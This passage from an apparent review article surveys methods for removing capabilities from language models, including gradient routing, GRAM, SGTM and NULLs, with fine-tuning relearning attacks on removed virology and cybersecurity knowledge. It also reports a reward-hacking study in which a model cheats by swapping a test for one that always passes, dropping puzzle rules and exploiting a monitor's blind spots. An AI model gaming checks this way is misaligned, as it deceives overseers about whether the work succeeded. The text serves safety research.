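| Adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning of a filtered base | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's results are within the margin of error of filtering's in every column. The fine-tuning attack raised the ratio on removed topics by about 0.09 for both, so the GRAM model seems to have learned about as much from it as models that had never been trained on those stories. MaxEnt removed less to begin with, and the capability then recovered almost completely, so MaxEnt had mostly suppressed what the model had learned.

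The adapters have a lower ratio on removed topics than GRAM does, but they are also worse on general stories. Because a weaker model does worse on everything, it's unclear how much of the difference comes from better removal. DEMix is an extreme case, with a ratio of 0.26 on removed topics but equally poor performance on everything else, so its low ratio isn't evidence of good removal.

Removal also worked with more modules. With 4 to 20 topics, GRAM's ratio stayed at about 0.9 on kept topics and between 0.65 and 0.74 on removed ones. After fine-tuning, the ratio on removed topics was between 0.71 and 0.84. The ratios on removed topics, both before and after fine-tuning, rose modestly as the number of topics grew, which Roland and colleagues expected because each topic then had less training data.

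### Four dual-use subjects

The 800-million-parameter experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Scientific papers have citations, formulas and section headings that ordinary web text lacks, so a model could do badly on virology papers simply because it had never seen that format. Roland and colleagues therefore included other scientific papers, processed in the same way, in the general data.

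The comparison covered five configurations, one with every module off and four with a single module on. Averaged over these, GRAM and the adapters had results close to those of filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology, compared with about 0.95 for the adapter. The other three modules were off, so deleting a module of the same size doesn't by itself damage virology.

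The simulated attacker in this experiment had 512 passages from each removed subject, about 1.3 percent of the original target text. The attacker fine-tuned the model on these passages for up to 200 passes, and Roland and colleagues recorded the lowest loss on separate test text. GRAM, the adapters and filtering all resisted the fine-tuning well, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. MaxEnt was the only post-hoc method tested, so the result does not show how GRAM compares with unlearning in general.

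The four modules have sixteen on/off configurations, and producing them all by filtering would take sixteen training runs. Roland and colleagues report results for six configurations, the five above and one with every module on. With every module on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module on, although it had never trained on labelled data with all four on. The researchers don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better than adapters do. The ten configurations with two or three modules on remain to be tested.

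### Missing labels

Real training data is rarely labelled completely. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels at random and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled text as general, so they trained the shared weights on about half of the target text. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with all its modules on. For this test, the researchers also reduced each module from 10 percent to 1.25 percent of the size of the baseline's feed-forward layers.

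With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both of the other methods. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's better removal to absorption, meaning that a module that already handles target data tends to do most of the learning from unlabelled data of the same kind.

The test was severe because half the labels were missing, but easy because they were missing at random, so the labelled half was a fair sample of the whole. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or disguised virology text, which may also be the text least like what the module has learned. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as a question for future work.

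### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes: 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, and 2 and 5 billion. The general data grew with the model, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and the target data was always 1 percent as large. At each size, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning ordinary language, which it can learn just as well from general text. A larger model also learns more of what is specific to the subject, and misses that part without the target data.

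The larger models also recovered less under fine-tuning, but the attack became relatively weaker as the models grew. It always used about half a million tokens per subject, which was roughly 22 percent of each subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2 percent for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this affects the trend. An attacker whose data grew along with the model's training text might do better.

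The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on. Roland and colleagues explain that they had fixed the gradient accumulation problem for this run but kept the oversampling of target text that was meant to compensate for it. They believe the right settings would have brought the virology result close to that of filtering, but they have not run that experiment. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so they have no estimate of random variation at those sizes.

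Roland and colleagues point out that even when the compute ratio falls, the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so half of the largest model's training run uses about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest model's whole run. A developer who wants to know whether a model with the module off could help someone make a pathogen needs to measure its absolute capability, because comparing it with its own baseline doesn't show this.

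### From prediction to real tasks

All of these GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it answers virology questions, finds software vulnerabilities or plans experiments. A model whose loss rises modestly could fail completely at a task that depends on a few rare facts, or perform almost as well as before at a task that needs only common ones. Shilov and colleagues considered their models, with at most 254 million parameters, too small for tests of dangerous capabilities to be informative. Anthropic says it isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

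Deletion also can't stop a user from putting dangerous information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues note that filtered models can use information supplied this way, and they expect the same of models trained with SGTM. On the forum LessWrong, where Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted a summary of GRAM, a commenter argues that removal would still be useful. The commenter's reasons are that a company that runs its own model can monitor prompts for such material, and that an attacker has to supply, and pay to process, a large amount of text that the full model wouldn't need.

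## What can be learned by testing with the module on and off?

Switching the module on and off allows a more targeted test than comparing average losses over a large body of text. A developer can ask the model the same question with the module on and with it off, then compare the answers. Both answers use the same shared weights, so the difference between them measures what the module contributes.

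The target data may have contributed more than the difference between the module-on and module-off results. Suppose the right answer to a virology question has a probability of 0.8 with the module on and 0.5 with it off, while a filtered reference model, trained without virology text, gives it 0.2. The module contributes 0.3, but training on virology text raised the probability by about 0.6. On/off testing alone would miss the other half of that gain, which is in the shared weights.

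### One model instead of two

Comparing the full model with a filtered one mixes the effect of the data with random variation between training runs. Training starts from random weights and processes the text in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as one draw from a range of possible models, and point out that it is hard to tell which differences come from the data and which from random variation between runs.

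*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured this noise by retraining small models several times on each of many random subsets of the training data. For an image classifier, the variance due to chance was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of data. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, it was only 0.19 and 0.39 times as large. But two random subsets differ in many examples, so noise would have mattered more if the researchers had removed a single source.

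In larger models, some results are stable between runs and others are not. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly between runs, even when the order of the data stayed the same. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model's average score over many tasks stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 in three runs, but the measured effect of a change in training on one grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

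Switching a module on and off avoids this problem because both conditions come from the same training run. The result still applies only to that run, and a module trained from another random start might have learned more or less.

### A test with 200 questions

Suppose that a developer asks 200 virology questions twice, with these results:

| | Right with module off | Wrong with module off |
|---|---|---|
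| Right with module on | 120 | 20 |
| Wrong with module on | 6 | 54 |

The model got 70 percent of the 200 questions right with the module on and 63 percent with it off. The result was the same both ways on 174 questions, so only the other 26 help show which condition is better. The model got 20 of these right only with the module on and 6 only with it off. If the module made no difference to accuracy, each of the 26 would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 0.9 percent of the time.

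This is the exact form of McNemar's test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses it to compare two language models, notes that it detects more than unpaired tests do because it controls for the difficulty of each item. There is also an approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. Here it equals 13² / 26 = 6.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1.1 percent. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact test when fewer than 25 answers change and the approximation otherwise.

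Now suppose that the developer had asked 200 questions with the module on and 200 different ones with it off, and had again got 70 and 63 percent. The second set might simply have been harder. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 200) ≈ 0.047

which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 16 points, so the module might have no effect at all. In the paired test, 13 percent of the answers changed and the average change was 7 points, so the standard error is

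√((0.13 − 0.07²) / 200) ≈ 0.025

and the interval runs from 2 to 12 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance per question. In the paired test, V is 0.13 − 0.07², or about 0.125, and detecting a difference of 7 points takes about 200 questions. With independent samples, V is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.443, and each sample needs about 710.

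Researchers can also compare two separately trained models on the same questions, as Miller recommends. The more the models tend to miss the same questions, the more this improves the precision of the comparison. A model with the module on shares most of its weights with the same model with the module off, so the overlap in missed questions should usually be greater than between two separate models.

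Two things can make the test look more precise than it is. First, chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so some answers would change even if the module's setting stayed the same. Miller advises scoring answers by the probability the model gives to the right one where possible, which removes this noise. Second, the questions may be related. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. In the same way, 200 questions about 40 viruses may provide little more information than 40 questions would.

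### Choosing the questions

What a change means depends on what kind of question it is. A test set for a virology module could include the following kinds:

| Kind of question | Example | Expected effect of switching off | What another result could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target text has the answer | A measurement from a single virology paper | Right answers become wrong | The shared weights have learned it, or the answer is easy to guess |
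| General text has the answer too | Whether viruses need cells to reproduce | None | The module has taken over general knowledge |
| The model can infer the answer | Whether a newly found herpesvirus can lie dormant, as its relatives do | Little or none | The model has lost more than specific facts |
| Neighbouring subject | How antibiotics kill bacteria | None | The module covers too much |

It is hard to know which kind a question belongs to, since nobody can read all of a model's training text. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing 200 authors and writing 20 questions about each. After making a model forget some of these authors, they tested it on those authors, other invented authors, real authors and general facts. Each group is less closely related to the target than the one before, so the results show how far any damage spreads.

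Even invented facts can be guessable. In a first version of the data, which GPT-4 wrote from a generic prompt, most of the fictional authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and their book titles were full of words like "echoes" and "shadows", so a model could have guessed some answers without seeing the biographies. Maini and colleagues fixed this by choosing birthplaces, birth years, genres and other details themselves before GPT-4 wrote the text. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* similarly requires the facts in relearning tests to be independent, so that learning some of them doesn't reveal the rest.

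With real data, the best way to tell whether a model could infer an answer is to test a filtered reference model on the same question. Without one, a right answer with the module off could come from either inference or leakage.

Each fact should also appear in several formats, such as multiple choice, free writing and yes-or-no questions, because a model can fail in one format and succeed in another, as Proud and Fram's edited models did.

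### The truth ratio

Maini and colleagues introduced a measure that doesn't require the model to write the answer at all. It compares the probability of a right answer with the probabilities of plausible wrong ones. Ghosal and colleagues use it for NULLs, turned the other way up so that a higher value means more knowledge:

truth ratio = P(right answer)^(1/n) / average over the wrong answers of P(wrong answer)^(1/n)

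Here n is the number of tokens in the answer being scored. Without the exponent, long answers would score lower because an answer's probability is a product with one factor per token. If a right answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15, its probability is 0.09 and the numerator is the square root of that, 0.3. If the wrong answers average 0.1, the truth ratio is 3.

Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as known when the ratio is above 1. This threshold is lenient, because a fact can pass even when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. For example, if the wrong answers score 0.5, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, their average is 0.14, so a right answer that scores 0.3 has a ratio of 2.1.

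The formula uses a paraphrase of the right answer because training can inflate the probability of one particular wording. But testing with a paraphrase can also miss what a model knows. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used post-hoc unlearning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned about the invented authors. They scored it by comparing its truth ratios with those of a filtered model, where 0 is a perfect match and more negative scores are worse. Unlearning improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced answers word for word. When they used the original wording instead of the paraphrases, the score was −31.05.

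One proposed measure needs no prepared answers. Two models answer the same questions, and the measure compares the probabilities they give to each other's answers. By this measure, many unlearning methods left a model further from the filtered model than it had been before unlearning. A developer could compare a module-off model with a filtered one in the same way. Because training is random, even two filtered models would not match exactly, so the developer should first measure how much they differ.

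### One article out of six million

Ghosal and colleagues ran the most detailed on/off test so far on their billion-parameter Wikipedia model, which gives each article its own combination of neurons. GPT-5 turned factual sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. Ghosal and colleagues then sorted the facts, using a program that finds passages with similar meanings and a model retrained without the target articles:

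- Shared facts appear in more than one article.
- Unique facts appear in one article only, and the retrained model gets them wrong.
- Inferred facts also appear in one article only, but the retrained model gets them right.

The first test compared 200 shared facts with 200 facts that appear in a single article. Switching off the article's neurons left the truth ratios of the shared facts largely unchanged. The ratios of most single-article facts fell towards zero, but some stayed high. The retrained model could also predict such facts, so their high ratios do not show that removal failed.

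Across all three groups, the average truth ratio with the article off was close to that of the retrained model. Ghosal and colleagues used the retrained model to separate unique facts from inferred ones, so that model was guaranteed to score low on the first and high on the second. The module-off model had no part in the sorting, so its agreement with the retrained model is real evidence. But a few facts with very high ratios can dominate an average, and similar averages don't show that the two models score alike on individual facts.

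Two post-hoc methods, gradient ascent (ordinary training in reverse) and negative preference optimization (NPO), did much worse. Both removed facts specific to an article and facts from similar articles at about the same rate.

A small on/off difference can mean that the model barely learned the facts in the first place, so the score with the module on matters too. In an experiment on a quarter of Wikipedia, Ghosal and colleagues varied the number of neurons per article. The average truth ratio with the module on was about 1 with 50 neurons and about 5.8 with 250, while the score with the module off showed no consistent trend. This wasn't a problem in the main experiment, where NULLs learned about as many article-specific facts as an ordinary model of the same size.

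### The Harry Potter books

The second experiment removed a much larger source, the seven Harry Potter books, from another billion-parameter model. This model had been trained on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the books. The reference model was the same size but was trained only on the web text.

The model predicted text from the books better than the reference model did when the books' neurons were on, and its loss matched the reference model's when they were off. The match is more informative than the rise in loss, because the loss can rise a lot and still fall short of the reference. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), an earlier design by the same researchers, switching off the memorisation neurons greatly raised the loss on memorised stories, but only to about 66 percent of the loss of a model that had not memorised them.

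On 200 fill-in-the-blank questions, truth ratios followed the same pattern, so the neurons had stored more than exact sentences. Ghosal and colleagues also gave the model the opening words of the first book. It mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, names that don't appear in the prompt, when the neurons were on, and wrote about a city council when they were off.

Results like these don't show that the removal will last. Roland and colleagues compared losses word by word and found that MaxEnt, like GRAM, raised them mainly on specialist words, but fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect.

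Ghosal and colleagues therefore attacked their model in two ways. In the first, a program searched for the shortest prompt, even a meaningless one, that made the model reproduce a given passage. They then divided the length of the passage by the length of the prompt. If a 10-token prompt produces a 30-token passage, the ratio is 3, and most of the text must have come from the model. With the books' neurons off, the ratios were comparable to those of the reference model.

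In the second attack, they fine-tuned the models on some text from the books and measured the loss on the rest. The model with the neurons off learned at nearly the same rate as the reference model, which was never trained on the books. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within 10 steps.

Harry Potter is an easier target than virology in that the books are full of invented names that are rare in other text, so training put little pressure on the shared neurons to learn them. Ghosal and colleagues ran both experiments at only one model size.

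### What "off" leaves on

In all of these experiments, "off" means that the program activates the neurons of the most similar other source. GRAM's switch, by contrast, sets a module's output to zero. The on/off difference in NULLs is therefore

score with the article's own neurons − score with the neighbour's neurons

and the neighbour can distort it in either direction. Suppose the question is where a certain footballer was born. If the closest remaining article is about the footballer's brother, it may supply the right town, and the footballer's own article will seem to have contributed nothing. If it is about a teammate from another country, it may make a wrong town more likely, and the article will seem to have contributed more than it did.

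This is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know what users will get after a removal, because the deployed model also falls back on the closest remaining source. It is less suitable for measuring what the shared neurons have learned. Activating no article would isolate those neurons, but the network never ran that way in training and might work badly. Averaging over several unrelated articles would be a useful additional control.

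The "on" condition is also somewhat idealised, because Ghosal and colleagues activated the correct source directly. A deployed model has to rely on the program to choose a single source. If a question draws on two articles, the program selects only the neurons of the closer one, so the model may fail to answer even though it has learned both facts.

The second weakness is that Ghosal and colleagues tested only removal requests that matched a source defined before training. Suppose someone asks for their date of birth to be removed, and it appears in both their own article and their employer's. It then counts as a shared fact, and the test treats its survival as a success. That is correct if a publisher is withdrawing one article, but it means the person's request has failed. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that copyright claims may call for sources defined by publisher or author, and privacy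 requests for sources defined as single documents, but even that doesn't solve the problem when several documents contain the same fact.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Ghosal and colleagues also propose using the switch for data attribution, or finding the training data responsible for an output. If switching off a source's module approximates retraining without that source, a developer could measure the source's effect on any answer by running the model with the module on and then off. This could show which sources add little, or where an answer came from. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes another design with attribution built in, though it currently traces predictions to individual tokens rather than whole sources.

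The Wikipedia results are encouraging, but attribution requires stronger evidence than removal. Even if the results match retraining on average over many facts, the measured effect on one particular answer could be wrong.

NULLs also activates only one article at a time. For any prompt, nearly all of the 6 million articles are already off, so switching them off changes nothing, even though they all helped train the shared neurons. The method can credit only the article that the program has already picked for its similarity to the prompt. Testing every article as a possible source would take about 6 million runs per question.

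Repeated facts cause a different problem. If ten articles state a fact, the model can still state it when any one of them is turned off, so the test gives each article almost no credit. That measurement is correct, because retraining without that one article would give the same result, but it doesn't show where the model learned the fact.

Repetition also makes some existing attribution methods much less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a 4-billion-parameter model and checked whether each method ranked the documents containing a fact at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them found fell from about 90 percent to under 10 percent for TRAK, a gradient-based method, and from 70 to 45 percent for EK-FAC, another such method. Changing the loss used to compute the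 gradients and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Nobody has yet tested switching a module on and off on a benchmark of this kind.

The standard way to check an attribution method is to retrain models on many random subsets of the data. The method predicts how each subset will change an output, and its score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the average results of retraining, where 1 means it put the subsets in the right order. For NULLs, the predictions would have to come from switching off the sources that each subset leaves out. Vary and colleagues cut the number of training runs needed to reproduce the usual score by a factor of two to five, but the check still takes many runs, which is expensive for a billion-parameter model.

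Switching a source on and off in one finished model can't detect effects of data that show up only when you compare several training runs. In a toy example by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from one run to the next.

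## Has the capability also been learned outside the module?

Switching a module off doesn't change the shared weights, so any virology knowledge stored in them remains. Developers need to check whether the shared weights contain more of this knowledge than a reference model trained on filtered data. That depends on how virology text could have influenced those weights during training. The tests must also be able to detect knowledge that isn't apparent in the model's outputs immediately after the module is switched off.

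### How target text reaches the shared weights

The most obvious way for the capability to be learned outside the module is through mislabeled training documents. Developers have to sort billions of documents with automatic classifiers, which miss some relevant documents and flag some irrelevant ones. Shilov and colleagues give the example of a classifier for hazardous biology, from the *Deep Ignorance* project, that finds 98 percent of the relevant documents. But only 44 percent of what it flags is relevant, and removing everything it flags discards more than 8 percent of the training data. A stricter threshold would save some of that data but miss more of the target text.

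Even when labels are correct, any rule that masks whole documents will let some facts meant for the module update the shared weights. For example, a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic is correctly labeled as history, but it may also explain how the virus spread.

Third, knowledge can reach the shared weights indirectly, through a module that is on while they learn from other text. This route probably transfers less than the other two.

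Finally, some training methods let labelled target text update part of the shared weights, by design or as a side effect. The table shows what each method blocks.

| Method | Labelled target text | Missed target text, and target facts in general text | Influence through an active module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing (Expand, Route, Ablate) | Partly blocked; output weights and unmasked layers still learn | Open | Open |
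| SGTM | Blocked | Open | Blocked on text labelled as general, open on unlabelled text |
| GRAM | Open on a chosen share of batches | Open | Open whenever a module is on and the shared weights learn |
| NULLs | Open | Open | Open |
| Adapters on a filtered, frozen base | Blocked | Open | Blocked |

No method in the table blocks the middle column, where data filtering also fails. With filtering or a frozen base, only the shared weights can learn missed virology text. With SGTM and GRAM, the module can learn it too, because unlabelled text passes through the whole network.

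Keeping the module off for all text labeled general would close the third route completely, but the module could then never learn from virology text that the classifier had missed. SGTM therefore keeps the module off only for text that the classifier confidently labels as general. The worst case would be a virology paper confidently labeled as general, since only the shared weights would learn from it.

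### Certificate decoders

Cloud and colleagues devised an early test for unwanted learning in their experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a separate network, called a certificate decoder, to redraw every digit from only half of the 32 numbers, such as the last 16, which were reserved for the high digits. This training didn't change the numbers.

The test uses a fresh decoder because it can learn to use whatever information the last 16 numbers contain. Deleting the first half and reusing the original decoder would be simpler, but that decoder learned with both halves present, so it might fail merely because its input looks unfamiliar. As a control, the original decoder redrew all ten digits well from the full 32 numbers, so the information about low digits was somewhere in the code. The certificate decoder for the last 16 numbers produced almost the same picture for every low digit,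 and this result hardly varied over 20 training runs.

A failed decoder doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a larger one might have found it. Decoding can also succeed without leakage. Cloud and colleagues also trained a compression network on only half of the digits, so nothing about the other half could have leaked into it, yet its encodings were good enough to redraw those digits with little error.

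A similar test for a virology module would train a small network to answer virology questions from the residual stream while the module is off. The result would be hard to interpret without running the same test on a filtered reference model. The small network could also learn virology from its training questions, so the test questions would have to cover facts that the training questions don't reveal.

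### Measuring leakage in tokens

Shilov and colleagues express leakage as an amount of text. They trained SGTM models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories. They then deleted the module, measured the loss on Spanish, and worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

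To find the numerator, they trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, then interpolated between the two closest losses.

In one run of the 64-million-parameter model, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. A filter that missed the same fifth would have a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model would train on the missed text in the ordinary way. The 64-million-parameter model's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled.

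Leakage was consistently lower in larger models, across four sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters. The module had one attention head and 64 neurons per layer at every size. Its share of each layer's neurons therefore fell from 12.5 to about 3 percent as models grew, so a proportionally bigger module can't explain the trend. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If target text that the classifier misses behaves the same way, filtering a larger model's training data requires a more accurate classifier. But 64 million parameters is tiny, and nobody has measured leakage this way in a model with billions.

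With a leakage of 0.007, the shared weights can hold much more than 0.7 percent of the capability, because a model learns far more from the first tokens of a new language than from later ones. Suppose an ordinary model's loss on Spanish is 8 with no Spanish training, 4 after a million tokens and 2 after all 718 million. In the run above, a module-off model with a loss of 4 would have a leakage of about 0.007, but it would have made two thirds of the possible improvement. Leakage also depends on the amount of unlabelled text. If a developer's classifier missed a billion tokens of virology, the same leakage would be equivalent to training on 7 million of them.

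Damage to the model can also make leakage look too low. Shilov and colleagues measured these losses without the logit calibration they used elsewhere, so a Spanish word that the deletion had only suppressed would count as one the shared weights had never learned. Spanish is also an easy test case, because most of its words don't occur in English stories.

Shilov and colleagues calibrated the losses in a broader comparison with filtering. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's loss on Spanish was almost as high as with a perfect filter, while an ordinary model trained on data from a filter that caught 99 percent of the Spanish was clearly better at Spanish. SGTM also had a higher loss on English, matching the filtered model's loss about 80 percent of the way through its training. When they varied the simulated classifier's accuracy, SGTM removed more Spanish ability than filtering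 did at almost every accuracy level. Its advantage was largest when the classifier found between 40 and 80 percent of the Spanish text, and it had none when the classifier found all of it.

In all these runs, the missed Spanish stories went into the unlabelled pile. None went into the pile that the program treats as confidently general, where the module is off. The experiments therefore don't test the kind of error that SGTM has no protection against.

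### Which weights does unlabelled text change?

To see where unlabelled text has its effect, Shilov and colleagues ran Spanish and English stories through a trained SGTM model without masking and computed the gradients. They divided the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, separately for the module and the shared weights, to get a relative measure of how strongly each text would change each part.

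Spanish stories mainly affected the module, and affected it much more strongly than English stories did. English stories mainly affected the shared weights, but the signals those weights received from Spanish stories were only slightly weaker. That is less reassuring because the module contains only about a thirty-second of the neurons and heads, so a change that is small relative to the shared weights could still be large in absolute terms.

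Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Spanish text might change the shared weights mostly in ways that also help with English, such as keeping track of who is speaking. Their measurement can't distinguish this from learning Spanish. They also measured a model trained with perfect labels, so the result shows what happens once a module has specialised, not whether it would specialise if many labels were missing from the start.

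### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues had already proposed an explanation for why missed target text might do little harm. They call it absorption, and it has three steps:

1. Labelled virology text builds features in the module that are useful for virology in general.
2. When the network trains on an unlabelled virology paper, these features help to predict it.
3. The prediction error is then smaller, so the shared weights receive a weaker signal to learn the same thing.

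The third step follows from the loss. The learning signal at the model's score for the actual next token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "latency" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the signal is 0.9. If the module's features raise the probability to 0.9, the signal falls to 0.1 for the whole network.

Conversely, if the shared weights learn to predict "latency" first, the module receives the weaker signal. Absorption therefore depends on the module learning first, which is more likely when many documents are labeled or when the developer samples the labeled ones more often.

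Cloud and colleagues tested this on the 28-million-parameter model whose target was stories about trees and forests. They labelled only some of those stories and treated the rest as general. After deleting the module, they measured how much the loss on forest stories had risen, both immediately and after fine-tuning the model on 64 forest stories. Whenever some labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss more than filtering did, by both measures. Although the unlabelled stories had trained the whole network, deleting the module removed much of what it had learned from them.

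DEMix did not show this effect. Unlabelled forest stories went through the general expert only, so the forest expert couldn't help with the prediction and the general expert received the full learning signal. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forest expert and using the general one improved predictions on forest stories, because the general expert had trained on far more text, including all the unlabelled forest stories. This contrast is the best evidence that absorption requires the module and the shared weights to work on the same text together.

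The labelled forest stories in this experiment were a random sample of all forest stories. In the 0.7-billion-parameter virology model, Cloud and colleagues instead limited the labels to 20 tokens, which they routed to the module. The lasting rise in loss on biology text extended beyond those tokens, so the module had also come to matter for tokens that they had not routed to it.

In a third experiment, on a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues let the single token "California" train only the weights that write to one chosen dimension of the residual stream. Afterwards, the output vectors most closely aligned with that dimension included those for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This is weaker evidence, because related words have similar output vectors in most language models, so anything that pushes "California" in one direction is likely to push "Oregon" the same way.

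Roland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly investigated whether absorption explains GRAM's results when half the labels are missing. A direct test would follow unlabelled documents through training and check whether the module learns their contents before the shared weights do.

### When the labeller has a blind spot

A real classifier might recognise papers on influenza but miss those on plant viruses. The network could then learn about influenza in the module and about plant viruses in the shared weights.

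Whether this happens should depend on how much the labelled and unlabelled papers have in common. A writing style or a laboratory method is useful across many papers, so features learned from the labelled papers should help with the unlabelled ones and start absorption. But knowing an isolated fact, such as the genome length of one virus, doesn't help to predict the genome length of another, so what the module learns from the labelled papers gives it no initial advantage in predicting such facts in the unlabelled ones.

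Cloud and colleagues' grid world included a mild version of the problem. The training program could check whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost in only some of the episodes, and the agent could see which squares were subject to checks. Ordinary training with rewards and penalties produced an agent that avoided ghosts when there was a check and walked to them when there wasn't. With gradient routing, the expert for diamonds also worked in unchecked episodes. Gradient routing with 5 percent of the squares subject to checks did about as well as the other methods with 30 percent.

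In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built in the blind spot. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor looks for cheating. Attempts it flags update only the adapter that will be deleted, and all other attempts update both. GRAFT also trains only the adapter that will be kept in a separate environment where cheating is impossible.

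The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to return a solution and code to test it, and was rewarded if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which the monitor always flagged. It could also cheat by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by swapping the puzzle for an easier one, but the monitor never flagged these.

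When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts in the ordinary way, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the rule in about 26 percent of attempts. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of attempts before the deletion and hardly cheated in any way afterwards. A version that updated both adapters on every attempt still cheated in about 22 percent of attempts after the deletion, so the routing explains GRAFT's lower rate.

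This is an excellent result for the method but provides little evidence about absorption, because the removable adapter had little unflagged cheating to absorb. The unflagged kinds of cheating never became common during training, presumably because the flagged kind already earned the full reward.

Experiments in six toy environments, using a model with 135 million parameters, are more informative. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for using words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged every such word except "indeed". Without any intervention, the model often used both words, and when flagged words were penalised, it always used "indeed". GRAFT suppressed both flagged and unflagged forms of cheating in all six environments. But routing was not the only intervention, because Ward and colleagues also penalised flagged cheating when only the adapter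 they meant to keep was on, to maintain performance on the intended task.

A 32-billion-parameter model was also trained on records of a stronger model's coding work, some of which contained cheating. After the module was deleted, the model never cheated, even when the prompt encouraged it, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered records.

These results suggest that absorption can still work when the labels systematically miss behaviour that closely resembles the labelled behaviour, as with "indeed" and "actually", which have the same function in a sentence. Nobody has run the corresponding experiment for knowledge, for example by labelling papers on some families of viruses and leaving the rest unlabelled.

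### Relearning tests

All the measurements above could miss knowledge that remains in the shared weights in a form the model can't use immediately. A relearning test checks for this knowledge by fine-tuning the model on target text. If the shared weights still contain the capability, the model should recover it faster than a filtered reference model learns it.

Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models. They fine-tuned all the weights on equal amounts of biology and other text, and counted the steps until their biology loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything. Weak filtering removed only the biology articles, and strict filtering also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. RMU is an unlearning method applied after training.

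| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

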